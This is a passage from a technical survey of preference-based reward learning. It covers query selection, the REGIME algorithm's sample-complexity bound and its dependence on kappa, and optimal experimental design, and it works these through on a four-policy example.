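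Mixtures solve this problem if the person can compare them. The learner writes the target direction as a weighted sum of the basis policies' value vectors. It puts the policies with positive coefficients in one mixture and those with negative coefficients in the other, then fills any remaining probability with "do nothing". To cut at 3/4, it compares B with a mixture that runs A 54% of the time. This method can produce any direction in the span of the candidates' value vectors, but the two mixtures may be so close in value that a person who only notices differences above some threshold can't tell them apart.

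Without mixtures or invented trajectories, the number of answers needed can grow faster than logarithmically. With two features, the unknown is a single point on a line, and choosing questions well takes exponentially fewer answers. But Ge and colleagues note that research on active learning, in which the learner picks its own examples, has found no such improvement in general for half-spaces in more dimensions.

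### Stopping when one policy is safe

A learner with a finite candidate set doesn't have to shrink the region to a point. It can stop as soon as one policy is good enough for every person whose weights fit the answers. Let $W$ be the remaining region. The learner can return $\pi$ if

$$\max_{w\in W}\,\langle w,\; \phi(\pi')-\phi(\pi)\rangle \;\le\; \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every other } \pi'\in\Pi .$$

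For each rival $\pi'$, the left side is a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly. Testing one policy requires solving $|\Pi|-1$ of these programs, but the learner can skip any policy that falls short by more than $\varepsilon$ at a point in $W$ it has already examined. The answers don't determine the length of $w^*$, so $\varepsilon$ is measured with the weights scaled to sum to 1. On this scale, C is worth 6 to the person in the example and A is worth 5.6.

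The table shows how much each policy could lose compared with the best candidate, in the worst case over all remaining weights.

| Answers so far | Range of $w_1$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C over A | 0 to 2/3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C over A, C over B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Before any queries, C is the safest choice, with a possible loss of 2. A designer who accepts that loss doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, the learner can compare C with the policy that might beat it by the most. A and B tie at first, so suppose the learner picks A. The person prefers C, which leaves B as the only policy that could still be better. The learner then compares C with B. The person prefers C again, so the learner can return C after two queries.

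Learning the weights takes more questions. A learner that halves the segment each time needs six questions to estimate $w_1$ to within 0.01. Even if it stops as soon as only C can be best, it needs three, because it cuts at 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 rather than where the best policy changes. If the person's true weight were 0.66, just short of the point where A overtakes C, halving would take seven questions, while comparing C with A and B would still take two.

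The stopping rule also handles long, thin regions. If the candidates barely differ along the region's length, the linear programs give small values and the learner stops. Otherwise, the programs identify a rival that could still win and a set of weights for which it would.

When the candidates are all the policies of an MDP, listing them is impractical. But for a fixed policy, the loss compared with the best alternative is a convex function of the weights, so it's largest at a corner of the region of possible weights. The learner can find this largest loss by planning once for each corner, although a region with many dimensions may have very many corners.

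### From regions to probabilities

Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the constraints in their method never conflict. Every cut passes through the interior of the region, so some weights always fit, whichever answer the person gives. But this means that if a mistake makes the learner discard the true weights, no later answer can reveal it.

A Bayesian learner can recover from a mistake, because it only lowers the probability of weights that conflict with an answer. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use the Bradley–Terry model for this. If $y_t$ is $+1$ when the person prefers the first option in query $t$ and $-1$ otherwise, the posterior distribution is

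$$p(w \mid y_1,\dots,y_t) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\sigma\big(y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle\big).$$

The distribution over possible weights has no simple closed form, so the learner represents it by a random sample of weight vectors, which it redraws after new answers.

The usual way to choose a question is to maximise mutual information, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. We can write it as

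$$I \;=\; H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is small when each hypothetical person would answer confidently. Comparing C with a copy of itself scores 1 on the first term but also 1 on the second, because everyone would have to guess, so the question is worthless. The best questions are those on which plausible people would firmly disagree.

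A person may have to wait while the learner finds the best question and redraws the sample. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose several questions at once, which also lets several people with the same preferences answer in parallel. The highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical, so Biyik and colleagues use a probability model that favours sets of questions that are both informative and varied. The drawback is that the learner can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones.

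### Asking about the choice instead of the weights

A learner that chooses questions by mutual information can end up asking ones that have no bearing on the decision. Suppose it thinks the person's weights are either $(3,2)$ or $(2,3)$, with equal probability. Asking the person to compare A with B would almost identify the weights, because under either set the person has a 99.75% chance of picking whichever of the two they prefer. The answer would provide about 0.98 bits of information out of a possible 1. But C is the best policy under both sets of weights, so the learner has no reason to ask.

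Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define the similarity of two rewards with a function $f(w,w')$, which is high when the two sets of weights lead to similar behaviour. For each possible question, the learner computes the average of $f$ over pairs of weights drawn from the posterior that each answer would produce. It asks the question with the highest expected average. Mutual information is the special case in which $f$ is the log of the posterior probability.

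For a finite candidate set, a natural choice for $f(w,w')$ is the negative of the reward that a person with weights $w'$ would lose by getting the best policy for $w$. For the two hypothetical people above, this loss is already zero, so the learner stops.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method with simulated people in three settings. In each, the options in the questions differed from those the learned reward was later used to evaluate. In the first, the reward had 15 features, ten of which followed a different distribution after training. In the second, the learner asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, then applied the reward to another model. The third used 11 measures of writing quality. Its questions were about comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and its tests used a philosophy forum. The new method beat mutual information in all three settings, by up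 to 85%.

Its advantage in these tests came partly from using information about the setting where the reward would later be applied, which mutual information does not take into account. The experiments don't show how many questions it would save if the setting stayed the same. The choice of $f$ also doesn't always have the effect the theory suggests. On the Reddit task, the version that maximised the likelihood of correct predictions did better even on the measure that another version was designed to maximise.

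An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues (2020) also focuses on behaviour. The learner looks for two plausible sets of weights where mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of value, and asks the person to compare the best behaviour for each. For example, people with weights $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ would each lose 18 units of value under the other's best policy, so the learner would ask the person to compare A with B. Ellis and colleagues point out that this method requires solving a planning problem for every set of weights it considers. With an explicit list of candidates, though, the learner only has to compute a few inner products.

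### Drawing the options from sampled weights

The learner also needs useful options to compare. To generate them, *CRED* draws weights from the posterior and keeps those that point in the most different directions. For each weight vector it keeps, it generates the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct, then scores every pair of trajectories by mutual information. In the four-policy example, sampled weights of $(4,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(1,4)$ would produce A, C and B respectively, but no positive weights would produce D. An outer search also varies the environment, for example by changing a road's surface from grass to gravel, to find a setting where the best pair is more informative.

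The simulations covered a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot choosing a route. Each had ten simulated users with different weights. *CRED* measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. The final correlations were 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, and the first two tasks passed 0.95 within four and ten queries respectively. A baseline that took trajectories from random behaviour did worse. Another baseline, which took them from the best policy for the average estimated weights, also did worse and levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either the sampled weights or the environment search also reduced accuracy or slowed learning.

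In a study with 25 people, each person answered six questions per task with each method.

| Method | Correlation, table task | Correlation, delivery task | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Best policy for the average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

These figures are medians. On the table task, the difference in accuracy from random behaviour wasn't statistically significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study measured how well each method recovered an assigned preference. A correlation over a grid also doesn't show whether the robot would choose the right route. With a reward correlation of 0.78, the robot might pick the best candidate every time or miss it often, depending on where the errors are.

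*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends mutual-information queries to rewards that aren't linear in known features. The reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters, too many to sample well. Zhou and Biyik restrict the parameters to a 200-dimensional subspace, approximate the posterior there by a normal distribution, and update it after each answer without retraining on earlier answers.

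With 60 simulated answers on each of 12 control tasks, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including ensembles of networks and random dropping of connections. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as a sampling method for the network's last layer. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, however, all the active methods produced policies that performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This fits the two-query example, where a more precise estimate of the reward wouldn't have changed the choice. When the reward is linear with a few features, the learner can sample the weights directly and doesn't need the subspace.

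### What random comparisons can teach

A learner can't always choose its questions and may have to use comparisons that someone else has collected. Ge and colleagues show that what it can learn from them depends on whether the goal is to predict answers or recover the weights.

When the answers are exact, the learner needs on the order of $(k + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ comparisons to predict the person's answers to new random questions from the same source with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. This bound holds for any source, because a direction that never comes up in training will rarely come up later. But the learner may know nothing about the weights in that direction, which could be the one in which two candidate policies differ.

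Random questions are also slower than chosen ones. If the cuts in the two-feature example fell at random between 0 and 1, the learner would need about 100 of them to narrow $w_1$ as much as six halvings do. If it instead drew random pairs from the four candidates, it would need 6.3 questions on average to be sure of C, mostly because it would have to wait for the comparison of A with C, the only one that can rule out A.

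Ge and colleagues prove that when answers are noisy, no learner can predict preferences efficiently for every source of questions. Their proof uses a source that only offers pairs of nearly equal value. At a difference of 0.01 under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the better option 50.25% of the time, so a learner must repeat the question over 200,000 times for the majority answer to be right with 99% probability. This limits policy selection less than prediction, because choosing the wrong option in such a pair lowers the value by only 0.01. They also show that prediction becomes efficient if the questions are spread widely enough to make near-ties rare.

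Noise can even help a learner recover the weights, because under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of each answer is informative even when one option in every pair is better on all features. Extending an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues, Ge and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ after $n$ comparisons by

$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat w-w^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top .$$

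The matrix $\Sigma$ records how often the questions covered each direction. Along a direction they never covered, the left side is zero however wrong the estimate is, so the bound does not limit the error there. If the questions covered every direction reasonably well, the estimated weights converge to the true weights, and the number of comparisons needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $k/\varepsilon^2$.

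Ge and colleagues conclude that choosing the questions is much more efficient under the same noise, requiring on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon$ questions, but this rate doesn't follow from their theorem. Near the required accuracy, the person's chance of answering correctly exceeds 1/2 by only about $\varepsilon/(4\sqrt{k-1})$, and the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of this margin. The number of questions is therefore at least of order $k/\varepsilon^2$, no better than for random questions with good coverage. With five features and an accuracy of 0.01, the inverse square alone is about 640,000, compared with a total of about 30 questions when answers are exact. The figure is so large partly because Ge and colleagues scale the features and weights so that no two options differ in value by more than 1, so even the easiest question gets a wrong answer 27% of the time.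 Their bounds don't show a faster rate from choosing the questions under this noise, but a learner that chooses can make sure it covers directions that random questions might miss.

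## Choosing policy pairs when answers are noisy

When answers are noisy, a learner can choose a set of comparisons that covers every direction in which the candidates differ, then fit one set of weights to all the answers. This wastes less information than repeating each question until the majority is clear, because every answer about policies A and B also bears on how A compares with C. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, REGIME, works this way and chooses all its queries before the person answers any of them.

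### How REGIME works

The learner starts by exploring the environment on its own to estimate the transition probabilities. REGIME works with any exploration method whose estimates are accurate enough. For every policy, they must be within $\varepsilon'$ of the true probabilities, on average over the states that the policy visits. Errors add up over an episode, so after $h$ steps the predicted distribution of states and actions can be off by $h\varepsilon'$. With $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the error can reach 0.02 after 20 steps. The learner then uses the estimated transition probabilities to estimate every candidate's value vector.

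Next, the learner picks $N$ pairs of policies. It keeps track of the directions it has covered in a design matrix $\Sigma$, which starts as $\lambda I$, a positive constant times the identity matrix. After choosing a pair with query direction $x_n$, the difference between the two value vectors, it updates the matrix to

$$\Sigma_{n+1} = \Sigma_n + x_n x_n^\top .$$

The next pair is the one whose direction has the largest norm under the inverse of this matrix,

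$$\|x\|_{\Sigma_n^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} x} .$$

The inverse shrinks vectors in directions that earlier queries have covered and leaves vectors in other directions long. The rule therefore picks the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain after the queries so far, and the calculation doesn't use any answers.

The learner then runs both policies in each pair once and shows the person the $N$ pairs of trajectories, all together or in any order. Once it has the answers, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make those answers most probable. If $y_n$ is $+1$ when the person prefers the first trajectory in pair $n$ and $-1$ otherwise, the learner maximises

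$$L(w) = \sum_{n=1}^N \log\sigma\big(y_n\,\langle w, \phi(\tau_n)-\phi(\tau'_n)\rangle\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, and standard software solves it quickly because $L$ is concave. The learner then returns the candidate with the largest estimated value $\langle \hat w, \hat\phi(\pi)\rangle$, where $\hat\phi(\pi)$ is the value vector the learner computed from its model.

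The choice of pairs doesn't depend on the person's weights, so the learner can show the same trajectories to someone else and fit new weights without making anyone wait while the program trains.

Zhan and colleagues also give a version for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features. There may be too many states to learn each transition, so this version estimates the value vectors directly. It treats each feature at each step as if it were the whole reward, and uses exploratory runs to estimate how much of that feature each policy would collect. The number of runs grows with the fifth power of the number of features and with the logarithm of the size of the policy class, but not with the number of states. The number of human answers is the same as before.

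### Selecting pairs in the four-policy example

Suppose the learner already knows the four value vectors and sets $\lambda = 1$. The table shows the squared norm of each direction before each of the first four queries.

| Pair | Direction | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | (6, −6) | **72** | 0.99 | 0.91 | **0.66** |
| A–C | (2, −4) | 20 | **2.25** | 0.69 | 0.57 |
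| B–C | (−4, 2) | 20 | 2.25 | **1.30** | 0.57 |
| C–D | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| A–D or B–D | ±(3, −3) | 18 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The bold figures mark the pairs the learner chooses. A and B are furthest apart, so they come first. The design matrix is then

$$\Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix}37&-36\\-36&37\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2^{-1} = \frac{1}{73}\begin{pmatrix}37&36\\36&37\end{pmatrix}.$$

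The A–B direction shrinks from 72 to 0.99. A–D and B–D shrink by the same factor, although the learner hasn't compared those policies, because D lies on the line between A and B. A–C and B–C now tie at $164/73$, or 2.25. If the learner picks A–C, B–C is next at 1.30, and then A–B has the largest norm again.

Before the second query, C–D is nearly as uncertain as A–C, even though its direction is the shortest. This is because the C–D comparison measures how much the two features matter together, and the A–B comparison gives no information about that.

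### Why repeated selection covers every pair

REGIME might seem to need a separate guarantee for each pair of candidates. It gets one for all of them at once, because it always chooses the most uncertain pair. Let $\pi^*$ be the best candidate and $\hat\pi$ the one returned. If the value vectors are exact, $\hat\pi$ has at least as high an estimated value as $\pi^*$, so

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi),\, w^*-\hat w\rangle \;\le\; \|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|w^*-\hat w\|_{\Sigma},$$

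where $\Sigma$ is the design matrix after all $N$ queries. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The loss is therefore small if the queries have covered the direction between the two policies and the weights fit well in the directions that the queries covered.

The learner doesn't need to know which direction separates $\pi^*$ from $\hat\pi$. In each round it chooses the direction with the largest norm, and adding queries can only lower a direction's norm. At the end, every direction's squared norm is therefore at most the average of the chosen directions' squared norms, each measured when it was chosen.

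That average has to fall as $N$ grows, because each query multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by a known factor:

$$\det\Sigma_{n+1} = \det\Sigma_n\,\big(1+\|x_n\|^2_{\Sigma_n^{-1}}\big).$$

In the example the determinant goes from 1 to 73, then 237, then 545. If every query had a large norm, the determinant would grow exponentially. But directions of bounded length can only make it grow like the $d$-th power of $N$. Zhan and colleagues use this to show that the squared norms sum to at most $2d\log(1+N/d)$, so for every pair,

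$$\|x\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \frac{2d}{N}\log\Big(1+\frac Nd\Big).$$

For two dimensions and 300 queries, the limit is 0.067. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be at least the squared length of the longest direction, which is 72 in the example. Setting $\lambda = 1$ simplifies the arithmetic but doesn't meet this condition.

The other factor, $\|w^*-\hat w\|_\Sigma$, depends on the noise in the answers. The learner chooses pairs by their policies' average features, but the person compares single runs. Zhan and colleagues account for this mismatch in their proof with a lemma from earlier work on Dueling RL, a method that queries people while it learns. On average, the mismatch adds information. The expected outer product of a random direction with itself equals the outer product of its mean with itself plus a covariance matrix, so random variation between runs covers extra directions.

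### How many answers the example takes

With the weights $(3,2)$ used so far, the person nearly always prefers the better policy. A less decisive person with weights $(0.3, 0.2)$ gives a better picture of noisy answers. This person values A, B, C and D at 2.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 2.5. If each policy always produces the same trajectory, the Bradley–Terry probabilities are

$$P(A\succ B) = \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.646, \quad P(C\succ A) = \sigma(0.2) \approx 0.550, \quad P(C\succ B) = \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.690 .$$

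For the majority answer to be right 99% of the time, the learner would have to ask about A and B roughly 60 times and about C and A roughly 540 times.

Suppose that it instead asks 300 questions, 100 for each of these three pairs, and that A beats B 65 times, C beats A 55 times and C beats B 69 times. The log-odds of these shares give three equations for two weights:

$$6w_1-6w_2 \approx 0.62, \qquad -2w_1+4w_2 \approx 0.20, \qquad 4w_1-2w_2 \approx 0.80 .$$

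No weights satisfy all three exactly. The maximum-likelihood weights are about $(0.301, 0.199)$, and C is the best policy under them. The shares in this sample happen to be close to the true probabilities, and a different sample of 300 answers could easily give a worse estimate.

To see how much the estimate varies, we can use the standard large-sample formula for the variance of a maximum-likelihood estimate. Along a direction $x$,

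$$\mathrm{Var}\,\langle\hat w, x\rangle \approx x^\top G^{-1}x, \qquad G = \sum_{n=1}^N \sigma'\big(\langle w^*,x_n\rangle\big)\,x_nx_n^\top .$$

The matrix $G$ is the design matrix with each query weighted by the slope of the logistic function at the true value difference. With $N$ queries split equally among the three pairs, the estimated difference between C and A has a variance of about $8.4/N$. After 300 answers, the learner ranks C above A only about 88% of the time. It takes about 1,130 answers to reach 99%.

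Only about 380 of these compare A with C directly, but they are as informative as 540 would be alone because the answers about the other two pairs also constrain the difference between A and C. A learner given the relevant comparisons in advance could use 540 queries on A and C and about 30 on B and C, which is half the total. REGIME can't do this because it chooses its queries without using any answers.

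Most of the answers are needed to separate two policies that are almost equally good. If the person would accept a loss of 0.2, returning A is also acceptable, and the learner only has to avoid returning B, since D never has the highest estimated value. About 75 answers are enough to avoid B 99% of the time.

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues covers the whole procedure, including errors in the learned model. Suppose the features at each step have length at most $R$ and the weights for each step have length at most $B$. If

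$$\lambda \ge 4HR^2, \qquad N \ge \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\kappa^2B^2R^2H^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon' \le \frac{\varepsilon}{6BR\sqrt{H^5d\log N}},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in $\Pi$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The number of human answers, $N$, is $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ to leading order if we treat $H$, $B$ and $R$ as constants. With $\lambda$ at its minimum, $N$ grows with the fifth power of the horizon $H$, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 32. Part of this growth arises because Zhan and colleagues allow different weights at each step, which makes $Hd$ unknowns in all.

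The number of candidates $|\Pi|$ doesn't appear in the theorem. The proof covers every direction in which any pair of policies could differ, so it applies equally to ten candidates and to infinitely many. That generality is useful when the candidates are all the policies of an MDP, but unnecessary when the list of candidates is short.

### Where $\kappa$ comes from

The constant $\kappa$ measures how little information a nearly certain answer can give. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, and its inverse is

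$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = (1+e^{-x})(1+e^{x}) = 2+e^{x}+e^{-x}.$$

If the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward, the reciprocal of that function's slope is 4 when the two options are equally good and grows exponentially with the difference between them. If the difference rises from 8 to 9, the probability of the more likely answer rises only from 0.9997 to 0.9999, so the learner needs thousands of answers to detect the change.

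Zhan and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ for $|x| \le r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, so $\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$. Their displayed formula has $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents, but they later write that $\kappa$ grows like $e^{r_{\max}}$. Their returns lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, so two returns differ by at most $r_{\max}$ and the smaller exponent matches the definition. The larger one would be right if returns could range from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$. When $r_{\max} = 3$, the smaller exponent gives a $\kappa$ of about 22 and the larger gives about 405, and the theorem squares $\kappa$, which widens the gap.

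Even with the smaller exponent, the bound is far more than the 1,130 answers estimated above for the example. To guarantee C, $\varepsilon$ must be just under 0.2. With $\kappa = 22$ and $d = 2$, the leading term $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is then about 49,000, without the other factors.

The bound can also increase when policies become easier to rank. Suppose the person becomes ten times as decisive, so the weights are $(3,2)$ again. C now beats A with probability 0.88, and seven repetitions of that query are enough for the majority answer to be right 99% of the time. But $r_{\max}$ is now 30 and $\kappa$ is about $10^{13}$, so the leading term rises to about $10^{26}$, even if $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the values. The bound is this large because the theorem limits the error in every value difference, including those too large to estimate from comparisons. The learner can't tell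 whether C is better than B by 8 or by 12, but it doesn't need the exact difference to choose between them.

Choosing the longest directions makes this worse when a person is decisive. With weights $(3,2)$, the slope is 0.0025 for A–B and 0.105 for A–C. Multiplying each slope by the squared length of its direction gives 0.18 and 2.1, so an answer about A and C is about twelve times as informative by this measure. REGIME still selects A and B first, because the slopes are unknown until the person has answered some queries.

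### Reducing the dependence on $\kappa$

Part of the problem is that the bound on $\hat w$ that Zhan and colleagues use is loose. It accounts for the fact that nearly certain answers give little information about the weights, but not for the fact that they are also less noisy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a tighter bound, in which the squared error in the weights grows with $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$. With REGIME's choice of pairs, this would reduce the leading order to $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$, or about 2,200 in the example.

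A bound can also use the slope at each option instead of the worst slope anywhere. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, do this for problems in which the learner tries one option at a time and sees a yes or no. Their bound for each option depends directly on the variance of that option's outcome. They also prove that for some of these problems, the number of trials needed to find the best option depends on $\kappa$, which they define as the smallest variance, so their $1/\kappa$ matches the constant here. This lower bound may not carry over to comparisons, because the learner can pair two good options and get an uncertain answer, even if the best option would have the most predictable outcome when tried alone.

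Zhan and colleagues' remedy is different: they ask smaller questions. In their action-comparison variant, the person sees one state and two actions, and says which action is better, assuming every later action is optimal. The probability of each answer depends on the difference between the actions' advantages, where an action's advantage is its value minus that of the best action in the same state. The learner chooses separate queries for each step of the episode, fits the advantages by maximum likelihood, and takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

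The number of answers then depends on $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ for $|x| \le B_{\text{adv}}$, where $B_{\text{adv}}$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost. In a 50-step journey where each step is worth up to 1, $r_{\max}$ is 50 and $\kappa$ is about $5\times10^{21}$. If the driver can always recover from a wrong turn at a cost of at most 2, $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ is only 9.5. For each step, the learner needs on the order of

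$$\frac{\lambda\,\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2B^2R^2H^2d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, so the total is $H$ times this.

The person's task is harder, however, because to compare two turns they have to imagine the best possible route after each one. The method also assumes that advantages are linear in known features, which doesn't follow from linear reward. And it builds a policy from the best action in each state instead of choosing from a list of candidates.

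A third approach avoids lopsided comparisons as learning goes on. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a setting where the learner shows two options in each round and both should be good. The first option is the best under the current estimate. The learner chooses the second jointly with a reward function that fits the answers so far, favouring options with a high estimated value and an uncertain difference from the first. When both options are within 0.5 of the best value, their values differ by at most 0.5, so the slope is at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25.

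For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponential factor no longer multiplies the term that grows with $\sqrt T$, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the method saturation-insensitive. But the second term can be enormous. With $d = 2$ and $B = 1$, the first term overtakes it after about 33,000 rounds. With $B = 3$, it takes about three trillion, if we ignore the hidden factors. The improvement is therefore mostly theoretical unless the range of rewards is small. The guarantee also concerns regret during learning, so it doesn't give a number of queries after which the learner can stop and return one policy.

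### Searching for pairs in a finite list

REGIME's rule for choosing pairs is hard to carry out when the candidates are all the policies of an MDP. A planner can maximise a weighted sum of features, but the rule maximises the norm of a difference, which is a convex function whose maximum could be at any of the exponentially many corners of the set of value vectors. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general, and they cite a proof that this kind of search is intractable even with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. They therefore generate policies from randomly sampled weights. Shao and colleagues search along separate axes for the same reason.

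With a finite list, the learner can check every pair. There are fewer than $|\Pi|^2$ pairs, and each takes about $d^2$ multiplications. A thousand candidates make 499,500 pairs, so with five dimensions each round takes around 15 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. The learner can also ignore any candidate, such as D, that isn't a corner of the convex hull, because some pair of corners always has the largest norm.

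### Fixing the shares in advance

The learner can work out what share of the queries each pair should get before asking any, instead of choosing pairs one at a time. Choosing these shares is a problem in optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take. Let $q_x$ be the share of queries with direction $x$ and let $M = \sum_x q_x\,xx^\top$. A D-optimal design is a set of shares that maximises the determinant of $M$.

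By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960, a D-optimal design also satisfies

$$\max_x\; x^\top M^{-1}x = d .$$

No other shares give a smaller maximum, because the average of $x^\top M^{-1}x$, weighted by the shares, always equals $d$. After $N$ queries in these proportions, every pair has a squared norm of at most $d/N$, apart from rounding. This removes the logarithmic factor in REGIME's bound.

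In the four-policy example, the optimal design gives one third of the queries each to A–B, A–C and B–C. All three directions have $x^\top M^{-1}x = 2$, which is the number of dimensions. The learner never queries the other three pairs, but their values are lower, at 1.5 for C–D and 0.5 for A–D and B–D. After 300 queries, the largest squared norm is about 0.0067, a tenth of the limit from the earlier bound.

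REGIME picks the direction with the largest norm, which by the determinant formula above is also the one that increases the determinant most. It is therefore a greedy method for finding a D-optimal design, which explains why it rotates among the same three pairs. Finding the best whole number of queries for each pair is a hard combinatorial problem, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. This guarantee holds because extra queries bring diminishing returns.

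### Replacing a factor of $d$ with $\log|\Pi|$

The Cauchy–Schwarz step in REGIME's proof protects against an error in the weights that points in the worst possible direction. With a finite list, only a few directions matter. The learner returns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy as long as

$$\langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi),\, w^*-\hat w\rangle \le \varepsilon$$

for each of the $|\Pi|-1$ other candidates.

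For any one of these directions, the variance formula from the example gives a bound. The slope is always at least $1/\kappa$, so $G$ is at least $NM/\kappa$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\langle\hat w,x\rangle \;\approx\; x^\top G^{-1}x \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{N}\,x^\top M^{-1}x \;\le\; \frac{\kappa d}{N}.$$

The estimate is approximately normal, so the chance that its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in a given direction is at most about $\exp(-\varepsilon^2N/2\kappa d)$. The chance that this happens for at least one of the other candidates is less than $|\Pi|$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

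$$N = \frac{2\kappa d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

Here $\log|\Pi|$ replaces one of the two factors of $d$. The learner doesn't have to know which candidate is $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ appears only in the analysis.

*An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) makes this step rigorous with a confidence bound for maximum-likelihood estimates under a fixed design. For a set $\mathcal X$ of directions, the bound's width contains $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}$ without an extra factor of $\sqrt d$. The normal approximation becomes reliable only after a first batch of answers, on the order of $\kappa d^2$ with an optimal design, but this batch doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

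The design has to be fixed because the derivation assumes that the noise in the answers is independent of the choice of queries. If the learner chose new queries based on earlier answers, those queries would depend on the noise in those answers, and the variance formula could fail. REGIME meets this condition because it collects every trajectory before the person answers any queries, so its data would support a similar bound for a finite list of candidate policies.

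Whether the trade is worth making depends on how $d$ compares with $\log|\Pi|$. Under the normal approximation, the number of answers needed is $\kappa d/\varepsilon^2$ times a multiplier. Protecting against errors in every direction with 99% probability requires a multiplier of about 15 for five dimensions and 136 for a hundred. For a list of 1,000 candidates, the multiplier is about 18 in both cases. Using the list therefore helps a lot with a hundred dimensions, but with five it's slightly better to ignore it. These problems usually involve few features, so many learners would gain nothing from the logarithm. A learner can use whichever bound is smaller.

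### Numerical rewards for comparison

Some of this difficulty comes from the comparisons and some from the number of candidates. We can separate the two by looking at the same problem with numerical rewards. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) estimates the values of a finite list of policies in one-step problems. For example, a clinic might want to compare several models that recommend treatments. The learner can easily see what every model would recommend for a patient, but it observes an outcome only when someone carries out the treatment.

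Their algorithm, PRISMA, uses the free recommendations to choose a mixture of the policies, follows that mixture to collect rewards, and fits one linear reward to all the data. With $K$ policies, it estimates every value to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of

$$\frac{(L^2S^2+\beta^2)\,\max(1,\rho^*)\log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

reward observations, up to further logarithmic factors. Here $L$, $S$ and $\beta$ are limits on the size of the features, the weights and the noise, and $\rho^*$ measures how hard it is to cover all the policies with one mixture.

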